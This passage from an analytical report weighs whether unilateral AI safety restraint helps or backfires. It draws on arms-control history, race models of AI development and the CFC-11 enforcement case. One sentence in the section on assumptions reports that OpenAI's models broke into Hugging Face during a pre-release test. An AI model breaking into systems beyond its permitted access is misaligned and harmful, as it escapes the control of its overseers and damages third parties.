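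The courts have since disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree.

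This is good evidence for the narrow claim that an actor who holds back alone can lose work to rivals who don't. But some of Anthropic's losses came from deliberate punishment, and it would have lost less if Hegseth had only cancelled its contracts. The Foresight drafters wanted governments to deny markets to companies that refused to follow responsible principles, whereas this government denied its market to a company for insisting on limits. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it.

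### When cheating paid

| Case | How anyone checked | What the non-compliant actors gained | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No inspection | A vast Soviet programme with no clear use | Failed talks on inspection |
| Warships | Declarations and intelligence | Slightly heavier cruisers; after leaving, carriers and giant battleships | Higher limits, then a much larger American fleet |
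| Intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites | Almost 100 missiles for Russia; a large force for China | American withdrawal |
| Armed drones | National licensing only | Sales and influence for China and Turkey | Looser American export rules |
| Military use of Claude | Contract terms | Defence work for OpenAI and xAI | Lawsuits |

Secrecy limited what the violators could do with their weapons. Japan could hide an extra thousand tons in a cruiser but would have struggled to hide an extra carrier while it was still in the treaty. The Soviet Union hid an enormous programme, but it could not threaten anyone with weapons that it denied having. No treaty limited China's missiles, so it could build as many as it liked and parade them through Beijing for the Americans to see.

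Secretly violating an arms agreement has brought the most military advantage when it prepared a country to reject or leave the agreement openly. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks or military aircraft after the First World War. In the 1920s the German army trained tank crews and pilots at secret schools in the Soviet Union, so it had experts ready when Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935. Five years later Germany conquered France. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and secretly made plutonium. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very unlikely.

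North Korea's nuclear programme and German rearmament are the best historical support for Drexler's fear. In both cases, the compliant side had some warning. International inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992. France and Britain knew a good deal about German rearmament but failed to stop it because they did not agree on an adequate response. France, unlike the United States in 1940, could not outbuild a rival that had cheated on an agreement and then left it.

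Such successes are rare among states that break nuclear agreements. Robert Rosner, in the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), calls it a "remarkable fact" that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has had so few major violations, even though sanctions failed to stop North Korea.

### Strict rules or missing inspectors

States have broken both total bans and milder limits, which suggests that strictness is not the main cause of cheating. The naval treaties let Japan keep a large modern fleet, and its navy still lied about the size of its cruisers.

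The history of the missile treaty is more informative because inspections ended while the ban stayed equally strict. No one has shown that Moscow built a new banned missile while American inspectors could visit its bases, and it began testing one, the 9M729, within about a decade of their departure. This fits the view that inspection matters more than strictness, but by then Russia was also richer and more hostile to the West, and its neighbours had more missiles. The inspectors might also have missed the 9M729 had they stayed, since they could visit only declared sites.

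The biological weapons treaty supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The Soviet Union already had a programme before the treaty existed, and it could have refused to join if the terms were too strict. It probably joined because it could keep the programme anyway. A milder treaty that allowed small stockpiles would have been even harder to check, because inspectors who found anthrax bombs would have had to count them to tell whether the limit had been broken.

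Inspection alone does not prevent cheating. Allied officers inspected Germany until 1927, but they could not reach its secret military schools in Russia. Inspectors who do find cheating can only report it to governments, which still have to act on it.

The critics have a stronger case when competitors are not bound by the rule. Inspecting American drone factories would not have reduced Chinese sales, and China would have built its missiles however carefully the Americans and Russians checked each other. In these cases the strictness of the rule hurt whoever obeyed it. A milder American policy on small armed drones would have kept some customers without breaking the international understanding. Anthropic could have kept its defence work by giving up its two prohibitions. Whether it should have done so depends on how much harm those prohibitions prevent, which we can't judge from the size of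 the contracts it lost.

### How far the record misleads

The most obvious gap is undetected violations, which nobody can count. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, the Soviet programme might have remained a rumour for much longer, and historians would have counted the biological treaty as a partial success. For every violation on the list, there may be others that ended quietly and whose records were destroyed.

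This gap probably contains many small or useless violations and few decisive ones, because a country that wins a war with a banned weapon reveals that it had one. But some advantages leave no such trace. A state that secretly reads its rival's coded messages for ten years may win every negotiation without going to war, and the rival may blame its own diplomats.

A more serious reason not to rely on this record is that governments choose which treaties to sign. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Reagan could give up ground-launched missiles because he had others at sea. Neither accepted a ban that could have been fatal if the other side secretly broke it. The cases therefore show that cheating seldom decides the outcome when the stakes are low enough for states to sign without much inspection. The stakes would be much higher in an agreement to halt work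 on superintelligence, if such a system could do what Drexler expected.

AI also differs from all of these weapons because ordinary customers want to buy it. Only navies buy cruisers, so Japan earned nothing from its excess tonnage. An AI developer that ignores a limit can sell the resulting model to banks and hospitals, and spend the money on a better one. Of the four arms cases, drones are the most similar to AI, and they are also the case in which outsiders profited most steadily. However, a laboratory that hides its best model to conceal a violation can't sell it, and must pay for the computing some other way.

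A hidden weapon like the Soviet Union's plague bombs is nearly useless until a war. A state with a secret, capable AI model would largely avoid this problem, because it could use the model in peacetime to break into foreign networks or design better weapons without revealing that the model existed.

The responses that rescued compliant states in the past were also slow. The Americans took about a decade to leave the missile treaty after Russia's tests began, and several years to outbuild Japan. If the lead between the best American and Chinese AI models is measured in months, a response that slow would come long after the model that provoked it was obsolete. The escalator clauses of 1936 are a more promising precedent, because the three governments had agreed beforehand what they would do if Japan built bigger ships. But they took more than a year to use the clauses, and Japan had begun both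 of its giant battleships before they raised the tonnage limit.

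## Whether total risk rises or falls when only some obey

We can learn from the history of arms control who gained from breaking agreements, but not how much safer the agreements made the world, because we can't observe the 1930s without the naval treaties. Researchers have therefore turned to mathematical models of technology races, most of them about AI. These models are poor at prediction, but researchers have to state their assumptions to build them, so when two models give different results, we can usually find out why.

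### Two developers in a hurry

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to dominate some field with AI. The race takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round the developers share b, the income from their existing products, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer takes every precaution, which costs it c per round, and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer takes none and works at a higher speed, s, but runs a risk, d, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and they split it if they tie.

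Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use the values b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 50%, the average earnings per round are as follows:

- **Both are safe.** Half the prize, spread over 100 rounds, is 50. Adding half of b and subtracting the cost of precautions gives each developer 51.
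- **Both are unsafe.** They finish in two thirds of the time, so half the prize is worth 75 per round. Adding half of b gives 77, and the risk of disaster reduces that to 38.5.
- **One is unsafe.** It wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and 2.4 of the income from products. The risk of disaster halves the total to 76.2. The safe developer gets the other 1.6 of the income, pays 1 for precautions and keeps 0.6.

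A developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 76.2 instead of 51 against a careful rival, and 38.5 instead of 0.6 against one that cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners and earn 38.5, although each would have earned 51 if both had been careful.

Suppose a safety rule covers both developers and only one obeys. The obedient developer earns almost nothing, so the competitiveness claim in the Foresight guidelines holds here in an extreme form. But the claim that total risk rises is false here, because the average number of disasters falls from one when both developers are unsafe to one half when only one is.

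### When a rule helps and when it does harm

The two developers would be better off under a rule that both obey if the risk, d, is high enough. The prize is so large in this example that we can ignore b and c, so two safe developers get B/2W each and two unsafe ones get (1 − d) × s × B/2W each. Being safe together is better when (1 − d) × s is less than 1, that is, when d is above 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, this threshold is 33%.

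Above a second threshold, developers become safe without any rule. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something different. Safe behaviour then tends to spread if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets B/2W from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2 × (1 − d) × s × B/2W from a safe rival and half that from an unsafe one, for a total of 3 × (1 − d) × s × B/2W. Being safe therefore earns more when 3 × (1 − d) × s is less than 1, or d is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78%.

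A rule is useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where developers cut corners although they would all prefer that nobody did. Above 78% they are careful anyway, and below 33% a rule makes them worse off. If the risk is 20%, for example, two developers who cut corners earn 61.6 each, compared with 51 if both are careful. A regulator who slows every corner-cutter from speed 1.5 to 1 reduces the earnings from cutting corners to 41.6, so both become careful and each loses 10.6.

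This is one of the best formal arguments against strict rules, and it holds even if everyone obeys them. But the calculation counts only the developers' earnings. Suppose each disaster also did bystanders harm worth 53 in the same units, about what one careful developer earns. Two developers who each have a 20% risk of disaster would cause 0.4 disasters on average, so the expected harm to bystanders would be 21.2, equal to the developers' combined gain from cutting corners. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds stay the same if the developers share the harm from each other's disasters, but that still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

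The thresholds also depend on the prize being close. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, far less than ordinary sales. Careful developers then do well even when the risk is 60%, partly because a developer can start out careful and retaliate if its rival is not careful. Much of the pressure to neglect safety comes from the belief that a huge prize is near. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the story of a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling.

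### Letting developers bind themselves

A regulator who wants to punish corner-cutting only when it does harm has to know the risk, which nobody knows very well for a new technology. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose avoiding this problem with voluntary pledges. Before the race, each developer can pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if its rival makes it too. A developer that signs and then cuts corners is slowed down as punishment, while one that refuses to sign can take risks without being punished.

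The most important type of developer in the model signs the pledge if its rival does, keeps it, and punishes a rival that breaks it. If its rival won't sign, it develops unsafely too. At a 50% risk, a developer that refuses to sign therefore races against another unsafe developer and earns 38.5, while one that signs can earn 51, minus a small cost for committing. When the risk is only 20%, refusing earns more than signing, so developers refuse and nobody punishes them.

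The pledge needs a sanction, because a cheat who escaped punishment would earn 76.2. Punishment works well in one set of simulations, where it reduces the cheat's speed by 1, making the cheat slower than a careful developer, and reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution that punishes broken pledges produces similar results without slowing the honest developer.

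These pledges are almost purely conditional rules, since each developer promises to be careful only if its rival does. They work better than OpenAI's clause on careless rivals because both sides agree before the race starts and can punish each other during it. However, like the rest of the model, they don't cover disasters that developers would survive and that would harm mainly other people. Developers facing that kind of risk have no reason to sign.

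### How far behind the laggard is

In the basic version of Han's model, a disaster ruins only the developer that causes it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, assumes that a disaster ruins everyone. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team in this model has a capability and picks a safety level from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins.

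Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing, can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger rises when the teams know more about each other.

How safe the leader is depends partly on the size of its lead. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and both consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the laggard could win with any level below 0.6. The leader therefore lowers its level to 0.3, where the laggard could win only by abandoning all safety, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the laggard would give up once the leader's level was down to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

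Suppose, under the same assumptions, that a rule binds only the leader. If the rule requires a safety level of 0.9, the laggard wins with a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 40%. If it requires only 0.5, the laggard wins with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. The leader loses in both cases, but only the milder rule makes disaster more likely, which is nearly the reverse of what the Foresight drafters warned about. The strict rule makes overtaking so easy that the laggard can be fairly careful and still win. This result holds only if the laggard wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, and the calculation ignores what the laggard does after winning.

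Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a laggard will use a technology before anyone has made it safe. Both sides consider a shared disaster worse than losing, and both can reduce the danger by waiting and learning. The laggard still gambles if it is highly hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance of winning.

A simplified example shows why both are needed. It assumes that a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the rival's victory counts as a loss of e, and the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning.

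- With a 40% chance of winning, it expects to lose 0.1 from disaster and 0.5e from defeat. That is better than losing e for certain if e is above 0.2.
- With a 1% chance of winning, it will gamble only if e is above 0.91, meaning that it considers defeat almost as bad as a disaster.

A laggard that is hopelessly far behind therefore gives up, and one that catches up can often wait. The race is dangerous when a hostile laggard is behind but close enough to win by gambling. Helping that laggard catch up could make the race safer, as could moving so far ahead that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results this way and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. Strict domestic rules that slow the leader can also bring a hopeless laggard close enough to gamble.

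They also find that safety research can increase the danger. If a weapon has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, two rivals may both leave it unused. If researchers cut the chance to 15%, both may deploy it at once. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, since the rivals are already using the weapon.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reexamine the effect of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, a race is less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins, however small the lead, which probably explains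 why they found that information raises the danger.

### Three companies and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much a common rule would slow AI companies down. Gan models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

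Going slowly gives safety researchers time to learn more before the most dangerous models exist. It also delays a company's profits and makes a rival more likely to win the market. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. Danger here is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe over the whole period.

If a common rule slows all three companies by a month, none of them falls behind the others. Each loses only the interest on a month's profits, 0.25%, so the delay is worth accepting if it reduces the danger by at least that much. A company that slows down alone loses the same 0.25%, plus 2.5% because it is less likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. Because it controls only a third of the danger, it will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. That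 is 33 times the reduction the companies would require if they decided together.

| Situation | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company adopts the slowest pace alone | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

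The 69-month rule is close to a halt, because each company would use 0.06% of its computing power to make models more capable, instead of 50%. Each company would still finish, because its computing power doubles every six months. The rule that adds a year is a better guide to what governments might accept, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe at almost one in two.

If only one of the three companies adopts the slowest pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the fall if all three adopted that pace. Most of the 18-point fall comes from having one fewer company taking large risks. The chance would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had not slowed down.

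By Gan's formulas, the company that holds back finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the market drops from one in three to roughly one in eighty. With milder restraint, the company loses less ground, but the risk also falls less. If one company cuts its capability research to 10% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

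In this model, a company that restrains itself alone therefore ruins itself but still makes the world somewhat safer. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of the companies' value. If the prize is smaller than Gan assumes, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

### Why audits do not slow the race

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, whose audits do not limit how fast companies develop AI. Each company therefore gains as much as before from speeding up. In the model, all three keep spending half their computing power on capability research.

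Audits could still lead companies to devote more computing power to safety. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The companies would limit that fall by also raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to the remaining 75%. With the same 25% for safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

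Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. Companies respond to the lower danger by going faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. This is a milder form of the reaction that Stafford and colleagues describe, because everyone is still better protected than before.

In Gan's model, a policy of every company publishing its capability discoveries immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule does, because nobody could get ahead and so nobody would gain by hurrying. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and withhold some discoveries, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

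### Where the numbers come from

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the actual danger. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the advantage of finishing early at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore can't test whether competition makes companies hurry, because the assumed speed largely determines the result.

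If the race carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, companies would go at least as fast as assumed even without competition, to get their profits sooner. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although these are for AI in general and not for a rushed takeoff.

The model also depends on safety researchers making steady progress. If they learned nothing from the extra time, going slowly would only keep the world exposed to dangerous AI models for longer. The racing companies would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

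Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops Gan's assumption that each company picks one pace and keeps to it. According to Gan's summary, the two firms in their model can race forever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

### Whether a country gains by pausing alone

Critics of the 2025 statement against superintelligence, such as the American Enterprise Institute, warned that an American ban would hand China an enormous advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that a state can have selfish reasons to hold back, sometimes even while its rival races. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement.)

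Their model has a leader and a laggard, and each can either race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Losing control costs both states C, which can be larger than the value of winning. Depending on C and the gap between the two states, one of four outcomes follows:

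- **Safe harmony.** Catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it doesn't.
- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.

According to the formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win will both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. Pausing becomes more attractive when the advantage from winning is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about who can win.

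Subversion is the outcome the Foresight drafters feared. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, and that C is 2. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls below 6%, because only a win by the laggard can now cause one. The leader expects a payoff of 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. The laggard expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races.

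This model is a better argument for slow, careful development than for the permanent ban that Senator Sanders proposes. A leader that "pauses" in the model still wins the race 62% of the time, so it must still be developing superintelligence, only with every possible precaution. A country that really stopped would have no chance of winning against one that carried on.

The 15% figure is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A chance that about half of researchers put below 10% is not obviously 15%. If we lower it to 5% in their formulas, two equal states will race until C reaches about 2.9 instead of 1.6. (Their formulas also assume that a smaller risk brings a smaller gain in speed.)

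Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump has since rescinded that order, so public alarm does not reliably change how a government acts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players carry on however large the shared catastrophe might be. This could happen, for example, if each side expects the other to deploy a dangerous system regardless. Catastrophe then looks equally likely whether or not a player holds back, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to Roussel's leader, because holding back makes catastrophe less likely even when the laggard goes ahead.

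Leonard Dung (one of Roussel's co-authors) and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes rivals more likely to race. A country that treats its rival's plans as fixed will therefore overestimate what it gains by racing. This argument would not apply to Roussel's Subversion outcome, where the laggard races whatever the leader does. It matters most in the Trust outcome, where each state does what it expects the other to do.

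### Rules that cover only part of the supply chain

A rule can also lower safety even when everyone it covers obeys. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze a simplified market in which one company develops a general AI model and a second adapts it for a specialized use, perhaps in hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

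In the simplest version, with the revenue split equally and no rule, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. Since the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, the developer spends nothing on safety, and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even. The final product has a safety level of 0.49, slightly lower than the 0.5 reached without the rule.

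A weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by contributing nothing, and the specialist only meets the minimum, so safety falls by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the developer then earns more by contributing as before.

Stricter rules on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as it was without rules, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to make this deal voluntarily. The rule lets them rely on each other to keep it, whereas without the rule the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised once the developer had done its share.

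This is a problem for people who want to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models. The EU's AI Act covers both, though its duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, regulating the developer alone raised safety slightly. California's SB 53 also focuses on the developer, so it avoids the problem of placing a weak rule on the specialist alone.

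The model is less relevant to catastrophic risk than to ordinary product safety. It assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital cares whether its software gives sound advice, but it won't pay extra for an AI model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. The model also includes no rivals, so neither company loses customers to one that ignores the rules.

### Which assumptions matter most

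In several of these models, an actor that obeys alone loses badly but makes an accident less likely. Whether that holds in reality depends partly on who can cause a disaster. In the models of Armstrong and Roussel, only the winner can cause one, so a careful loser affects the risk only if it changes who wins or how much safety the winner gives up. In Gan's model, each company adds to the danger from the start, so one company's restraint helps even if it was unlikely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's choices matter more for safety. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test before their release, which suggests that a company can do harm long before anyone has won.

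The models also differ on how rivals respond to restraint. In Gan's model, companies mostly slow down a little when one of them drops back. In Armstrong's, the laggard takes only as much risk as it needs to win, so it becomes safer when the leader is much slower. In Stafford's, the laggard may take more risk if slowing the leader gives it a chance worth gambling on. A leader that obeys a strict rule could therefore lower or raise total risk, depending on how hostile its closest rival is and how far behind that rival started. The knowledge-sharing pact in *The IAEA Solution* is meant to avoid this problem by giving the laggard a reason not to race.

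The largest disagreement is about how bad it would be for the wrong side to win. Han and Gan count the developers' earnings, which are the same in total whoever wins. Roussel's model includes how much each state cares about winning but leaves out what the winner does to everyone else, which was the subject of Drexler's argument for staying ahead.

In Roussel's example, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points and raises the chance that the laggard wins safely by about 22. If we measure both harms against a safe victory by the leader, the pause is worthwhile when catastrophe is more than about 2.4 times as bad as the laggard's victory. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be unpleasant but survivable should therefore want the leader to pause, while those who expect a totalitarian winner to kill its own people,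 as Drexler did, may consider the two outcomes almost equally bad and want the leader to race.

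## Whether rule-breakers can be detected and put at a disadvantage

Breaking a rule no longer benefits an actor if someone catches and punishes it, suppliers refuse to sell it what it needs, or nobody will buy what it makes. The Foresight drafters hoped to use all three measures against anyone who ignored their principles.

Detecting violations works against actors who are bound by the rule and break it. Outsiders, who are not bound by it, have committed no violation, so exposing them achieves little unless other countries have another way to pressure them. Denying inputs works against both groups if suppliers obey the rule. Closing markets also works against both, but only if they want to sell to people who obey it. A secret military laboratory has nothing to sell, so other governments have to find it or cut off its equipment.

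In his preface to the volume edited by Harris, Robert Rosner observes that models of effective governance assume someone can identify and punish violators. He thought that nuclear material could be traced to its source to some degree, but that tracing was much harder in biology and perhaps practically impossible in information technology. But a country needs a building full of machinery to train a large AI model, and that building is easier to find than the source of a computer virus.

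### The banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11 is an artificial gas that manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has since joined, rich countries had to stop producing it by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010.

Scientists can check compliance with the ban on CFC-11 without visiting factories. The gas has no natural source, and sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of it each year, so the amount in the air would fall at that rate if nobody released any. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected a slower fall that would speed up as the leaks ran out.

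In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2013, although countries were reporting almost no production. The northern hemisphere had more of the extra gas than the southern. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases, which suggested a source in East Asia.

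Other scientists then combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the weather to work out where the polluted air had come from. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That explained 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has established where the remainder came from, because few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

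The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found out who was using CFC-11. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that the EIA bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers online, tested them and found the gas in mixtures for making foam. The EIA's explanation partly supports the critics of strict rules. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and from 2013 it phased out the chemical that had replaced CFC-11. According to the EIA, the replacement became expensive, so some foam makers secretly went back to the banned gas.

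At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates denounced the EIA's report as "baseless accusations", but between August and October their government inspected 1,172 companies. It found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. It also found two illegal production sites that accounted for 29.9 tonnes, less than 1% of the amount that air measurements implied for a single year. China ran a second national campaign in 2019. It also gave its inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to informers.

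In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in one year. This brought them back to 52,000 tonnes, about the level of 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the drop, give or take 30 percentage points. The researchers think increased enforcement was probably the cause. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China began to decline in 2017 or 2018, so some violators may have stopped before the publicity.

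Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the treaty appeared to have passed "a major test", but the violations had gone on for about five years before anyone published the evidence. Montzka and colleagues estimate that secret production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Much of that gas is still inside foam and will leak out for decades. Even so, they expect it to add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere, compared with 300 by 2100 if production had continued.

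The treaty's members did not punish China. According to Yang, China avoided formal blame because it responded energetically. China did raise its own penalties for companies in 2024. The members have since approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, but EIA (2025) still lists weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for much longer than the Chinese foam makers' use of a banned ozone-depleting gas, because a laboratory can contain its germs, while some of the gas escapes from a foam factory. Inspectors in China often visited the roughly 50 companies that legally made ozone-depleting chemicals. The foam makers were harder to monitor because they were small and numerous, and nobody expected them to return to a chemical that had supposedly disappeared.

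### Trade with countries outside the treaty

When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, most developing countries had not joined. A chemical company could have moved to one of them and carried on. The drafters tried to prevent this with UNEP's *Article 4*, which barred members from importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members after January 1990 and from exporting to them after January 1993. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and some other products that contained the chemicals. A non-member was exempt from these limits if it proved that it was meeting the treaty's requirements.

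South Korea is perhaps the most important example of a country that changed its policy, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its own factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so cutting off its imports of them would soon have had little effect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and under the treaty it risked losing American and European markets for goods made with the chemicals. South Korea joined the treaty in 1992.

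A year later the treaty's technical experts advised against carrying out this threat. Manufacturers had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and the finished boards carried no detectable trace of them. A similar problem would arise with AI, because a customs officer couldn't tell whether a company had designed a drug or a battery with a forbidden model.

Threats alone would not have persuaded India and China to join, because they had large home markets and wanted money first. Rich countries set up a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with $80 million more if the two joined. As more countries joined, the market outside the treaty shrank, which made staying out less attractive. The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the fund and the ten extra years developing countries had to comply, but it found very few cases of factories moving abroad to escape the rules.

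The treaty's members also used trade limits and payments to deal with a violator, Russia. It missed the deadline for rich countries and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries that had recently left communism, according to *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996). In 1995 the members restricted Russia's exports over its objections. Donor governments later paid its factories to close, and production ended in 2000.

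All this was easier because chemists had found good substitutes for most uses, often more cheaply than industry had predicted, so countries that joined could still have refrigerators. But a country that gave up superintelligence would have no other way to do what a rival might do with it.

### Tankers that evade the rules

In December 2022 Western governments barred their shipping and insurance companies from handling Russian crude oil sold above a capped price. Russia and its traders moved much of the oil to a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance.

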